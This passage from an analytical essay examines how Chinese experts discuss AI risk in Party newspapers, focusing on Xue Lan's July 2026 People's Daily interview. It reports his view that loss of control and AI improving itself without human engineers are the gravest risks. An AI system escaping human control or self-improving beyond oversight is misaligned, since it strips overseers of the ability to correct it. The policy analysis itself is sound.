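By Logogram's reasoning, Gao had leeway in February 2025 because the leadership had asked for AI safety oversight without defining the risks. He had used such leeway in an engineering journal but did not use it in People's Daily. An expert's freedom therefore seems to depend on the outlet as well as the topic, and silence about catastrophe in a Party newspaper, including Guangming Daily, is poor evidence that the author isn't worried about it. Jiang states confidently that AI will remain a tool, but Fang's focus on doctors and drivers doesn't show that he considers more extreme risks unreal.

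Xue Lan, a scholar of technology policy at Tsinghua University, does seem to give his own opinion in a July 2026 interview with People's Daily, a Party newspaper. The newsletter Pekingnology translated the interview. Xue praises Xi's "vision and foresight" and China's sense of responsibility, as one would expect. He also calls loss of control the most concerning risk of AI and says that humanity must keep ultimate control. Asked whether a pause in AI development could work, he describes a cycle in which AI improves itself without human engineers, and says that this stage "must be avoided".

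Xi had made it safer for Xue to raise loss of control by talking about it two weeks earlier, but Xue's concern is older than the speech. According to Sheehan, Xue co-authored the 2023 paper on extreme risks with Yao and chaired the committee that wrote the 2021 norms. In those norms, the committee called for AI to stay under human control two years before Xi did so in his initiative, so when Xue insists on ultimate human control now, he is at least partly repeating what his own committee wrote. Jiang and Fang both published after the July speech and quote from it, so one would have to read their earlier work to know whether their concern about control is as much their own as Xue's is.
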